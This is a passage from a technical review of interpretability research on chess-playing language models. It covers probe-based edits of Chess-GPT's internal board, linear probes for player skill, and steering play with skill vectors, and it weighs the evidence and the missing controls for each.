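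To check whether any edit of the same size would have changed the moves, Davis and colleagues added random vectors as long as the probe vector. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe vector. So the model tolerates most edits of this size, and the direction matters. But this control is less demanding than it looks, because in 768 dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction and so hardly changes the probes' outputs. Subtracting the vector for some other piece or square would have been a stricter test, but they don't describe doing this.

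Davis and colleagues also tried transplanting activations by adding those the model produced six tokens later in the same game. The model then put 0.550 of the probability on moves legal on the original board and 0.620 on moves legal on the later one. They conclude that the transplant carries too much information. The design may also have contributed to the poor result, because six tokens normally make three single moves, so the other player is to move in the later position, and adding the two vectors mixes both positions.

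Baldwin had more success in Othello by replacing the activations entirely. He ran the probe in reverse to compute a vector for a desired board and overwrote the residual stream with it. In one example, the model then clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Across about 28,000 replacements, errors were lowest at layers 4 and 5.

Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely worked. Davis and colleagues made another 403,848 edits using two kinds of vector built from autoencoder features. One came from a linear probe trained on the features, and the other from the difference between average features with and without a given piece. Both raised the legal probability only slightly above the unedited model's 0.41. The gain was statistically significant, as even tiny effects are in a sample this large, but too small to be useful in practice.

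Success also varied by square. Among about 286,000 edits to Black's pieces, those involving a black queen on a1 had the worst results, and results for queens were poor along White's entire back row. Promotion may be the reason, since black pawns promote on that row and most of the model's illegal moves also follow promotions.

### Turning one opening into another

Davis and colleagues also give an example that moves pieces instead of just deleting one. In the Scandinavian Defence, White moves a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5 (e2e4 d7d5 in UCI). White's e4 pawn can now capture on d5, and the model gives this pawn 75.8% of its probability. The edit adds a black pawn on d7 and another on e5, and removes the ones on d5 and e7:

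$$u = W_{d7}[p] + W_{e5}[p] - W_{d5}[p] - W_{e7}[p]$$

Each *W* is the table of probe weights for a square, and [*p*] selects the column for a black pawn. The new board is the position after e2e4 e7e5, where the e4 pawn has no legal move because a black pawn blocks it and there is nothing for it to capture.

After the edit, the model gives the e4 pawn almost no probability and the d2 pawn 76%. One sum of four vectors therefore changed four squares together. Moving the d2 pawn is legal on the new board, but after e2e4 e7e5 human players most often bring out the knight from g1. It is therefore unclear whether the edited model plays as it would if the text had led to this position. A single example cannot show how common such choices are, and the legality scores would not detect them.

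### How large an edit should be

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, measured how the best size of an edit depends on the length of the game. They define the size, η, relative to the length of the activation vector after layer normalisation, the step that rescales the vector before a layer reads it. An η of 0.5 means that the edit is half that length. They tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 over the first 25 moves of 500 games. For move *x*, the middle of the range that works is approximately

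$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

This gives an edit size of 0.56 for the first move, 0.39 for the second, 0.33 for the third and almost exactly 0.3 from the fifth onwards. On the first move, too large an edit does little harm. On later moves, only a narrow range of sizes works, and an edit of 0.3 succeeds 92% of the time.

Davis and Sukthankar offer two explanations, which they did not test. The best edit size may fall because each further token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than the tokens before it. The range may narrow because the activations hold finer detail later in the game, which a large edit would overwrite.

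The half-million edits all used an η of 0.5. They began at the fifth token, in White's second move, where the formula's recommended value is already 0.39 or less. Overly large edits may therefore explain part of the gap between 0.888 and a perfect score.

### Whether the model uses the probe's own direction

The edits show that moving the activations along a probe's direction changes the model's play to fit the altered board, but not that the model itself stores the piece along that direction. A vector at 60 degrees to the model's own direction makes the same change along it if it is twice as long, though it also makes a larger unwanted change in other directions. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports an example in models trained on more than one version of the Othello rules. Vectors from a probe for one version edited the boards of another almost as well as that version's own vectors, even where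 the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

The best direction for reading the board is also likely to differ from the best one for editing it. Suppose a pawn adds 1 to the first of two activations, and some unrelated fact about the game adds a varying amount x to both. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels x. Its direction is (1, −1), but the pawn changes the activations only along (1, 0). Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations removes the pawn's contribution, but it also changes the second activation, which other parts of the model may use.

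*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this pattern in three general language models. It compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. At one end was a direction that corrects for such shared variation, and at the other was the plain difference between the average activations of two groups of texts. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing the output was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for reading the concept was. In chess, the corresponding vector would be the average activation with a pawn on c2 minus the average without one. Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report editing the board with this vector, although Davis and colleagues' autoencoder version resembles it.

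The best layer for editing the board differs from the best layer for reading it. Karvonen's probes read the 8-layer model best at layer 6, but his edits worked best at layer 5. In a preprint of their article, Davis and colleagues report the best edits at layers 3 to 7 and the best readings at layers 7 and 8. They argue that an edit fails if it is made before the model has worked out the board or after the model has used the board to choose a move. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds a similar gap in larger models that handle several kinds of input.

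The importance of the layer helps explain an apparently contrary result. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models on UCI games and concluded that in most of them the board read by a probe has no causal role in predicting the next token. One model was trained, like Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games. Against it, an opponent that chose legal moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible forced an illegal reply in only about 6% of games, compared with 29% for an opponent that played the model's own preferred moves. In all 24 models, the change in activations that would most improve the probe's reading was also nearly perpendicular to the one that would most improve the next-token prediction.

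These probes read only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect. A model could use the board in its middle layers and still have an unused copy of it in the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity's result is therefore good evidence that the board representation in the last layer has no causal role, but it is compatible with successful edits to earlier layers.

### Why some edits fail

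After Karvonen's edits, about 8% of the 16-layer model's moves and 10% of the 8-layer model's moves are illegal on the altered board. In Davis and colleagues' experiment, the edited model still assigns about 11% of the probability to illegal tokens. Two likely causes are that the edit is the wrong size and that it damages the model's representation of neighbouring pieces.

The model may also undo the edit. The earlier tokens still describe a game in which the pawn is on c2, and later layers can restore that information. Baldwin saw this in Othello-GPT, where the internal board mostly reverted to the true one when he replaced it too early.

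Even a perfect edit might sometimes fail, because a model can have the right board and still choose an illegal move. When Balogh and Jelasity's opponent forced illegal moves from the model trained on human games, only 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. Errors in that board could not explain the other 81%.

Unfamiliar positions make such errors more common. Against an opponent playing random legal moves, the same model made an illegal move in 11% of games that began with ordinary openings and in 50% of games that began with 60 random moves. Deleting a piece without a capture also creates positions unlike those in human games. Karvonen's 92% therefore depends on both how well the edit worked and how well the model can play from unfamiliar positions, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

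## Reading the players' skill

The moves of a game determine the board exactly but give only uncertain evidence of the players' strength. An estimate of strength would still help Chess-GPT predict the next character, because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position.

### Why strength helps to predict moves

Let *h* be the game so far, *m* a possible next move and *s* a level of skill. The probability of the move is a mixture of its probabilities at each level:

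$$P(m \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(m \mid h, s)$$

The weight *P*(*s* | *h*) is the probability that the player is at level *s*, given the moves so far. Bayes' rule supplies it. Start with the share of players at each level, multiply by the probability that such a player would have made each of the earlier moves, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. With only two levels, the log-odds are a running total over the player's moves:

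$$\ln\frac{P(\text{weak} \mid h)}{P(\text{strong} \mid h)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{strong})} + \sum_t \ln\frac{P(m_t \mid h_t, \text{weak})}{P(m_t \mid h_t, \text{strong})}$$

Suppose half of all players are weak, and in some position a weak player makes a certain blunder with probability 0.20 and a strong player with probability 0.02. The blunder is ten times as likely from a weak player, so seeing it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log-odds that the player is weak. An ordinary good move, with probability 0.36 for strong players and 0.30 for weak ones, subtracts only ln 1.2, or about 0.18. The last column shows the chance of another such blunder in a similar position.

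| Moves so far | Log-odds of a weak player | Probability of a weak player | Chance of another blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.110 |
| One blunder | 2.30 | 0.91 | 0.184 |
| One blunder, one good move | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.181 |
| One blunder, 13 good moves | −0.07 | 0.48 | 0.107 |

In this example, 13 ordinary good moves offset the evidence from one blunder about the player's strength. A model that ignored the player's earlier moves would always put the chance of another blunder at 0.11. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Knowing the player's strength for certain would cut the average penalty for predicting whether the player blunders by about 14%.

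The formula describes the best predictions but doesn't show how a network arrives at them. A network could reach similar probabilities through many separate associations, for example between losing a queen early and losing a rook later, without storing a single quantity that represents a player's strength.

Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, applied the Bayesian method directly. They trained seven simple models, one for each band of Lichess ratings, to predict a move from the four moves before it, without being given the board position. They then assigned each new game to the band whose model gave its moves the highest total probability. Using the first 16 single moves, this method picked the right band 31.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

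With the first 100 single moves, accuracy fell to 26.8%. More evidence cannot make a correct Bayesian estimate less accurate on average, so the models' probabilities must be wrong later in the game, when the last four moves carry little information about the position. Still, the model for the chosen band guessed the next move up to 6.6% more accurately than a method that took the most confident guess from all seven models, although this advantage almost vanished around the 50th single move.

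A mixture can also run over individual players instead of skill levels. For *Mixture of Masters* (2026), Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues made copies of the 16-layer Chess-GPT and trained each one further on the games of a single grandmaster. They joined the five strongest copies with a router, a small component that weights each grandmaster's copy according to the game so far. The router blends the copies inside the network, not their final move probabilities, so the method only resembles the formula. The players in the training games have an average rating of 2,817 and differ little in strength, so hidden facts about a player other than strength could also help to predict a move.

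### The two skill probes

Karvonen trained linear probes to predict White's rating from Chess-GPT's activations between turns 25 and 35, reasoning that earlier moves would provide too little information. A regression probe, which outputs a number, was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 points for the same probe on a network with random weights.

Most games in the dataset have ratings between 1550 and 1900, which makes any method look accurate. If that range holds half of the ratings and they follow a bell curve, always guessing the mean rating would give an average error of about 207 points. The probe on the random network may therefore have learned little about individual players.

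Karvonen then trained a probe on an easier task, classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050 and leaving out everyone in between. The probe has one column of weights for "low skill" and one for "high skill", so in effect it reads a single direction, the difference between the two columns. Karvonen's first blog post reports an earlier version with slightly different cut-offs.

| Network | Correct, below 1550 or above 2050 | Correct, below 1516 or above 2029 |
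|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| 8 layers, trained | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 70.2% | 65.8% |

With the later cut-offs, training removes about two-thirds of the errors. The 70% accuracy for random networks is harder to interpret without knowing the sizes of the two groups, because always guessing the larger group can score above 50%.

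Networks built to estimate ratings give some idea of what accuracy is possible. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a network that receives the true board after every move. Its average error on Lichess games was 239 points without clock times and 182 with them, compared with 346 for guessing the average rating. Without clock times, which Chess-GPT also lacks, the network cut the error by 31% compared with guessing. Karvonen's probe cut it by 30% compared with a random network. The similarity is only suggestive, because the baselines differ and Omori and Tadepalli's ratings are more spread out.

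A single game gives limited evidence of a player's skill. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, sorted chess players into eight rating bands of 200 points each. Their method combined a learned strength score, a measure of the player's mistakes, and the average log-probability of the player's moves under nine models that imitate players rated from 1100 to 1900. From one game, it found the right band 32.2% of the time and was within one band 78.8% of the time. From 20 games, it found the right band 86.2% of the time. Part of Chess-GPT's 150-point error must therefore come from limited evidence rather than a poor representation.

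### Where in the network the probe works best

The skill probe is most accurate at the last layer, while the board is easiest to read from the layer about three-quarters of the way through the model. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, then uses the skill estimate to help choose a move in the final layers.

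The model may estimate skill before the last layer, even though the probe's accuracy peaks there. In the earlier experiment, the probe on the 16-layer model already reached 89.2% at layer 12. Some of the last layer's accuracy may also come from the predicted move, because the final activations differ depending on whether the model predicts a typical beginner's move or an expert's.

In random networks, the skill probes also become more accurate with depth, which Karvonen calls peculiar and doesn't explain. Accuracy may rise because each layer of random attention mixes in more of the earlier text. Deeper activations would then contain rough counts of the characters so far, including those that mark captures and castling. If these counts differ between weak and strong players, a probe could use them to predict skill even though the network has learned nothing about chess.

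### What the probes may be reading

Leaving out the middle ratings raises the accuracy even if the underlying estimate is no better. An unbiased estimate of a player's rating, with normally distributed errors that average 150 points in size, would distinguish a player rated 1700 from one rated 1900 about 70% of the time, and a player rated 1550 from one rated 2050 about 91% of the time. The 90.5% accuracy is therefore roughly what would be expected from the regression probe's error, and it does not indicate finer knowledge of skill.

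The classification result also leaves open whether the model stores skill on a linear scale, because a flat boundary could separate the lowest and highest ratings even if activations for rising ratings followed a curve. A researcher could test for a linear scale by scoring players rated 1600, 1700, 1800 and so on along the same direction and checking whether the score rises steadily. The regression probe is better evidence on this point because it used the middle ratings, but its advantage over the random network is modest.

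Karvonen acknowledges that the probe may also respond to things that are only correlated with skill. These include blunders, the material each side has left, the choice of opening and how unusual the position is. Skill can only be estimated from the moves, so a probe that depends on blunders could still be reading the model's estimate of skill. But it is unclear whether the model combines the evidence into a single estimate or the probe does so itself.

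A linear probe can add up separate features, so it could read the material on the board without any direction for skill. The model already represents each piece along a direction, and material is approximately a weighted sum of these features. Opening choice is another plausible source of the skill reading, since Zhong and colleagues' models beat chance from the first eight moves by each side. Unusual positions clearly affect the reading, because the probe labels 99.4% of games that begin with random moves as low-skill.

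If opponents tend to have similar ratings, a probe trained on White's rating can also predict it from the quality of Black's play, or of the game as a whole. Omori and Tadepalli did not give their network one player's rating when it estimated the other's, partly to keep it from simply predicting a similar number.

Karvonen's data show that training makes information about ratings much easier to extract with a weighted sum, but they do not establish that any of these possible explanations accounts for the result. A stricter control would train a classifier on only the opening, the material and the current board, then compare its accuracy with the skill probe's 90.5%. If it came close, the probe's accuracy would be little evidence that the model has a separate estimate of skill.

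As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the skill probe. Davis and colleagues trained their own chess model on games by players rated from 700 to over 3000, a range well suited to testing for skill, but they probed the model only for the board. Frisoni and colleagues reused Karvonen's model to study individual style. Results from the rating estimators show that games contain evidence of skill, but not that a language model represents skill along a direction in its activations.

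### One position, different routes

The board and the players' skill depend on the game text in different ways. For the legal moves, the route to a position hardly matters, but much of the evidence about skill lies in that route. Compare these two openings:

`1.e4 d6 2.Qf3 Nf6 3.Qg3`

`1.e4 d6 2.Qg4 Nf6 3.Qg3`

Both games lead to the same position. In the second, White put the queen where Black's bishop could take it for nothing, and Black didn't take it. A reader can't tell the games apart from the final position alone, but the moves give good reason to think that both players in the second game are weak.

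A model that estimates skill should therefore have different activations in the two games. Consistent with this, Davis and colleagues found that different routes to a position give similar but not identical activations, although they did not test whether skill explains the differences. Material and piece placement are the same in both games, so running the skill probe on pairs like these would show whether it detects anything beyond the current board.

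*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the moves leading to a position help to predict what a human will play next. It introduces Maia-3, a family of models that, unlike Chess-GPT, receive the board and both players' ratings. A version without earlier positions predicted 54.0% of human moves, and one with the seven previous positions predicted 55.4%. The gain was largest for weak players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the history provides information about the player beyond the rating.

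The history also has other uses. The version without it received no information about castling rights or the opponent's last move, which people often respond to. Extending the history from seven positions to 31 brought no significant gain, so the useful information seems to be in recent moves. A long history might matter more to Chess-GPT, which must infer the ratings that Maia-3 receives as input.

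### Models that receive the rating

Maia-3 represents a rating *k* as a point on the line between two learned vectors:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\, e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\, e_{\text{strong}}$$

A rating of 1500 is thus 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". Monroe and colleagues adopted this approach from Allie, a language model of chess moves that receives both players' ratings in this form before the first move (*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). The designers of these models made rating linear at the input, so the models provide no evidence about why Chess-GPT, which receives no rating, should develop a direction for skill.

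Models that take a rating as input allow a cleaner test of what skill changes inside a network, because a researcher can vary the rating and keep the position fixed. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each attention head of an 8-layer Maia-3 in turn and measured how much a move's score changed. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of these effects increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers for four kinds of fork. It also increased for blunders, which the model became less likely to play. Rating therefore affects how several layers of Maia-3 contribute to a move. If Chess-GPT works similarly, skill could influence its computation before the final layers that Karvonen emphasises.

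Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied an earlier model, Maia-2, in positions where it blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. The model represented threats about as well at low settings as at high ones, but at low settings it often failed to act on them.

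Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final linear map from activations to moves, separately for each concept. At rating settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the map only on activations from the highest rating setting, so the activations at low settings already contained the information needed for the better move. This resembles Karvonen's proposal that skill influences the choice among moves while the model computes the board state separately. However, Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so the result shows only that a network given the rating can work this way.

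## Steering play with the skill vector

If Chess-GPT uses the skill probe's direction to choose its moves, pushing the activations towards "strong player" should raise its win rate, and pushing them towards "weak player" should lower it.

### Two ways to build the vector

Karvonen built skill vectors in two ways. In one, he subtracted the skill probe's low-skill column of weights from its high-skill column and scaled the result to length 1. Adding the high-skill column alone, or subtracting the low-skill column alone, also changed the model's play, but using the difference between the two columns worked best.

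The other method, called contrastive activations, needs no probe. Karvonen ran 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games through the model, averaged each group's activations between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}$$

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (1.0, 0.4) in strong players' games and (0.2, 0.6) in weak players' games. The skill vector is the difference, (0.8, −0.2). It includes anything that differs on average between the two groups, including typical material and openings, whether or not the model treats it as evidence of skill.

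To steer the model, Karvonen added a multiple of the vector to the activations *x*:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive scale α pushes towards strong play and a negative one towards weak play.

### Where the vector goes and how large it is

Although the vector comes from turns 25 to 35, Karvonen added it at every character of the game, and it worked at all stages. He did this by changing a bias. Each layer of the model ends with a small neural network, whose last step multiplies its internal values *g* by a matrix *W* and adds a bias *b*, a list of 512 constants that is the same for every input. If *r* is the residual stream before this step, then

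$$x + \alpha v = (r + Wg + b) + \alpha v = r + Wg + (b + \alpha v)$$

Adding α*v* to the bias once therefore has the same effect as adding it to the activations at every position, and it requires no extra computation. The edited model has the same architecture as Chess-GPT and differs only in a few thousand bias values.

The table gives the settings that worked best, all of which used contrastive vectors. Its layer numbers start at 1, whereas those in Karvonen's list appear to start at 0, as in his code.

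| Model and aim | Layers changed | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, stronger play | 5 to 8 | 0.1 |
| 16 layers, stronger play | 12 to 16 | 0.1 |
| 8 layers, weaker play | 4 to 8 | −0.2 |
| 16 layers, weaker play | 2 to 16 | −0.1 |

A scale of 0.1 is a substantial intervention because the code in *chess_llm_interpretability* sums the activations from all the sampled moves of a game before averaging over games. If each game contributes about ten moves, the vector is about ten times the average difference per move, and a scale of 0.1 adds roughly the whole gap between a typical weak and a typical strong position. The residual stream also carries each addition forward to later layers, so after four or five additions the activations may lie well beyond those of a typical strong game.

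Karvonen required steered models to make more than 98% legal moves, to rule out scales so large that they break the model's play. That limit is fairly loose, because at exactly 98%, with independent errors, only 45% of games would reach the model's 40th move without an illegal attempt. If illegal attempts lose games, they may explain some of the losses of the models steered towards weak play.

### Results against Stockfish

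Each version of Chess-GPT played 5,000 games against Stockfish 16 at level 0. Karvonen stopped games after 90 turns and gave the win to any side that Stockfish judged to be ahead by more than a pawn. He limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move instead of a fixed time, which may be why the unsteered models score a few percentage points higher here than in the earlier matches, where they scored 64% and 46%. Games began from the normal starting position in half of the settings and with 20 random moves in the other half.

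| Model and start | No steering | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen's headline result, that steering multiplies the win rate by up to 2.6, comes from games with random openings, where the 16-layer model's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same model's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

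Ratings make these changes easier to compare. The standard Elo formula converts a win rate *p* into a lead of *D* points over the opponent:

$$D = 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

After random openings, steering towards strong play adds about 230 points for the 16-layer model and 155 for the 8-layer model. From the normal start, it adds only about 23 and 36 points respectively, while steering towards weak play takes away about 490 points from each model.

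The small gains are larger than sampling error alone would usually produce. The standard error of a win rate over *n* games is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

because draws only reduce the variance. With 5,000 games, this is about 0.65 percentage points for the 16-layer model. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain of 2.7 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.5. For the 8-layer model, the gain is 5.2 points, with an interval of roughly 3.2 to 7.2.

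These intervals do not account for the search over settings. Karvonen tried various layers and scales and reported the best results, which are usually partly lucky. If 20 settings had no effect, the best would still beat the true win rate by about 1.2 points on average. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the chance that any of 20 useless settings would show a gain of 2.7 points is at most about 3%. Karvonen also lists only one positive setting per model, not one for each kind of start. If he chose it on the games with random openings, the search did not inflate the gains from the normal start. Playing new games with the settings fixed in advance would remove this bias.

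Contrastive activations improved play after random openings more than the probe's vectors did, the best of which reached win rates of 42.2% for the 16-layer model and 24.7% for the 8-layer model. But the probe's vectors were better at weakening the model from the normal starting position. They cut the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, compared with the 11.9% and 5.5% in the table for contrastive activations. Karvonen nevertheless writes that contrastive activations did better in all his skill tests, perhaps because he also took the legality of the moves into account.

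### Karvonen's explanation

In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen proposes that the drop from 69.6% to 16.7% occurs because Chess-GPT is imitating weak players. Chess-GPT predicts how a game will continue, and a game that starts with 20 random moves looks like the work of very weak players, so a good predictor should predict more weak moves. Karvonen compares this to GPT-3, an early large language model, which answered nonsense questions with more nonsense but could flag them as nonsense when prompted to. The drop could also mean that Chess-GPT has learned only superficial patterns, which fail in unfamiliar positions.

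He tested the idea by running the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. If the idea is right, the vector cancels the model's estimate that the players are weak and so restores ability the model already had.

The mixture formula from the previous section shows why the same vector could help so much more after a random opening. Suppose again that weak players blunder with probability 0.20 and strong players with probability 0.02. Suppose also that the log-odds that the player is weak are −2 in a normal game and +4 after a random opening, and that steering can raise or lower them by 4.

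| Start | Chance of a blunder, no steering | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.179 |
| Random moves | 0.197 | 0.110 | 0.200 |

In a normal game, Chess-GPT already predicts few blunders, so steering it towards strong play helps only slightly, while steering it towards weak play makes it much worse. After a random opening, steering it towards strong play makes a large difference.

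Pushing the models further toward weak play in randomly opened games lowered the 16-layer model's win rate from 16.7% to 5.9% and the 8-layer model's from 15.7% to 3.6%, losses of about 200 and 280 rating points. This contradicts the fourth prediction, at least in this simple form, because the push should change almost nothing if the model already treats nearly every such game as a weak player's. A model with many levels of skill could still move from "weak" to "very weak". The large change to the activations could also have simply damaged the model's play.

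Karvonen also offers another explanation for the small gains from the normal starting position. The average rating in the training games is 1690, which is above Chess-GPT's own strength. The model may therefore already be playing as well as it can, so raising its estimate of the players' skill would not help it find better moves.

Steering recovered only about half of the win rate lost to random openings, 26.5 of 52.9 percentage points for the 16-layer model and 15.6 of 33.9 for the 8-layer model. Karvonen does not know whether a better intervention would recover the rest or whether the model really plays worse in such positions. Random openings do not weaken every player in this way. In 5,000 fast games, Stockfish at level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves.

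*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that learned from games against itself, also computes better moves than it plays. The study applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which move each would produce. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not, often because the later layers favoured safer play. Steering against that preference recovered 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela never learned to imitate weak players, so Karvonen's explanation for why a model drops good moves does not apply to it. But the result makes it more plausible that a vector can bring out ability a chess model already has.

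### Other explanations for the gain

The vector may correct for unusual positions instead of low skill. Weak players probably reach unusual positions more often than strong players, so the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups should include a component that reflects how unusual the positions are. After a random opening, subtracting that component could bring the activations back into the range that later layers received in training. Play would then improve even if the model did not estimate the players' skill.

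The probe's 99.4% result does little to help us choose between these accounts. The probe has only two possible outputs, and its training data contained no random openings. If it relies partly on how strange a position is, it will label nearly all games with random openings as low-skill, whichever account is correct.

Researchers could test these two explanations by having strong engines continue the game after the random moves. If the model plays badly because it estimates that the players are weak, it should raise that estimate as good moves accumulate, and its play should recover without steering. If it plays badly because the position is unusual, its play should stay poor for as long as the position stays unusual. Researchers could also check whether steering makes the board probes more accurate in these games, which would suggest that steering corrects the model's representation of the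 board rather than changing its estimate of the players' skill.

Another possibility is that the skill vector merely makes likely moves likelier. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* mentions earlier work in which a transformer trained on human games played better than the players it learned from when it sampled at a low temperature, which favours the likeliest moves. If the vector works this way, it would have a similar effect, provided that Chess-GPT sampled its moves in these matches.

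### The missing controls

Karvonen compared every steered model with an unsteered one, using two model sizes and two kinds of starting position. He also steered in both directions, which is a useful control because a vector that only caused damage would lower the win rate with either sign. The positive sign raised the win rate in all four comparisons. However, the two interventions were not exact opposites, since he used different layers for each direction and, in the 8-layer model, a different scale.

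The drops in win rate are weaker evidence than the gains, because almost any large disturbance makes a chess model play worse. Karvonen does not report results for a random vector of the same length added at the same layers. In the board edits by Davis and colleagues, random vectors hardly changed the model's moves, but they might do more harm when added at 15 layers and at every character.

Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-2's activations and amplified features related to a chess concept that mattered in the position, such as a threat to a piece. At rating settings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%, so most of the gain depended on choosing the right features.

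Even the random features produced a gain of 1.9 points. Jiao and colleagues used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low skill settings, and when a model is already choosing badly, almost any change to its choice may help a little. Chess-GPT is in a similar situation after a random opening, so some of its improvement there could come from disturbance alone, although its gain of 26.5 points is far larger than any the random features produced.

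Even a random vector may be too weak a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examined a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. Its probe detected whether a piece was pinned to its king, and shifting the activations along the resulting direction changed the model's evaluation of the position. But a shift of the same size along a "placebo" direction, for a king and a long-range piece merely standing on the same line, had a larger effect, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular. Shifting along the pin direction also rarely changed the recommended move. For Chess-GPT, a comparable placebo would be a vector for material, game length or how unusual the position is.

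Karvonen's experiment also has no target rating. A scale of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular strength, so the results don't establish whether the vector can set skill to a chosen level or only make play better or worse. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* tested control over a chosen level with Allie, which receives both players' ratings. Allie played people on Lichess with its rating input set to match each opponent. Without search, it performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but only at 2136 against players rated around 2500. The average gap between its strength and its opponents' was 127 points. An input rating can therefore control strength quite well over a wide range, but it cannot make the network play above its ability.

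Researchers could run the same test on Chess-GPT. They would find the scale that corresponds to each of several ratings, then check in new games whether the model reaches those ratings and plays the moves that people at that level play. Win rates alone cannot distinguish a model that plays like a weak human from one that simply plays badly. Testing intermediate scales would also show whether strength rises steadily along the vector, which cannot be determined from only the best positive setting and the best negative one.

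### Maia-3, which receives the rating

In Maia-3, changing the players' strength requires no search for a vector. The formula for its rating input can be rewritten as

$$e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$$

Each extra 100 points of rating adds another 2% of the same difference vector. This has the same form as Karvonen's steering formula, with the rating in place of α. However, training determined only the two end vectors, and the designers' formula fixed each rating's position between them. Monroe and colleagues note that entering the rating as a single number would have given the model the same capacity.

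Allie places ratings on a straight line by design, for practical reasons. A separate token for every rating would have left too few games per token, and the model would have had to learn that 1500 is close to 1505 and far from 2000. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns a separate vector for each, without requiring the vectors to form a line. If those 11 vectors did form an orderly line, the pattern would have come from training rather than been built in, and the same is true of a steady skill scale in Chess-GPT.

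The designers fixed the line only at the input, and training determined how the rest of the network responds to it. Litman measured this response by removing attention heads from the version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, which has 16 heads in each layer. He defined the average depth of the heads' work as

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

where *m* is the total size of the changes caused by removing the heads in layer *l*.

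Litman collected 500 forks for each of four kinds of piece, all attacking the king and queen at once, and repeated the measurement at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The table covers the positions in which the fork was the model's first choice at every rating. The last two columns each span 400 rating points, so they cover the same distance along the input line.

| Forking piece | Positions | Increase in depth, 700 to 2500 | Of which 700 to 1100 | Of which 2100 to 2500 |
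|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 layers | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The depth rose with every 100-point increase in rating for all four pieces, but most of the rise came at low ratings. So equal steps along a straight line at the input have very unequal effects inside the network. The same could be true of Chess-GPT's skill vector, so doubling its scale might not double the change in strength.

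One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, two heads in later layers became four to eight times more important as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total. The average depth, weighted by each head's contribution, can therefore increase without early heads contributing less. For example, if a head in layer 2 contributes 0.6 at every rating while a head in layer 5 goes from 0.2 to 1.2, the average depth rises from 2.75 to 4.0.

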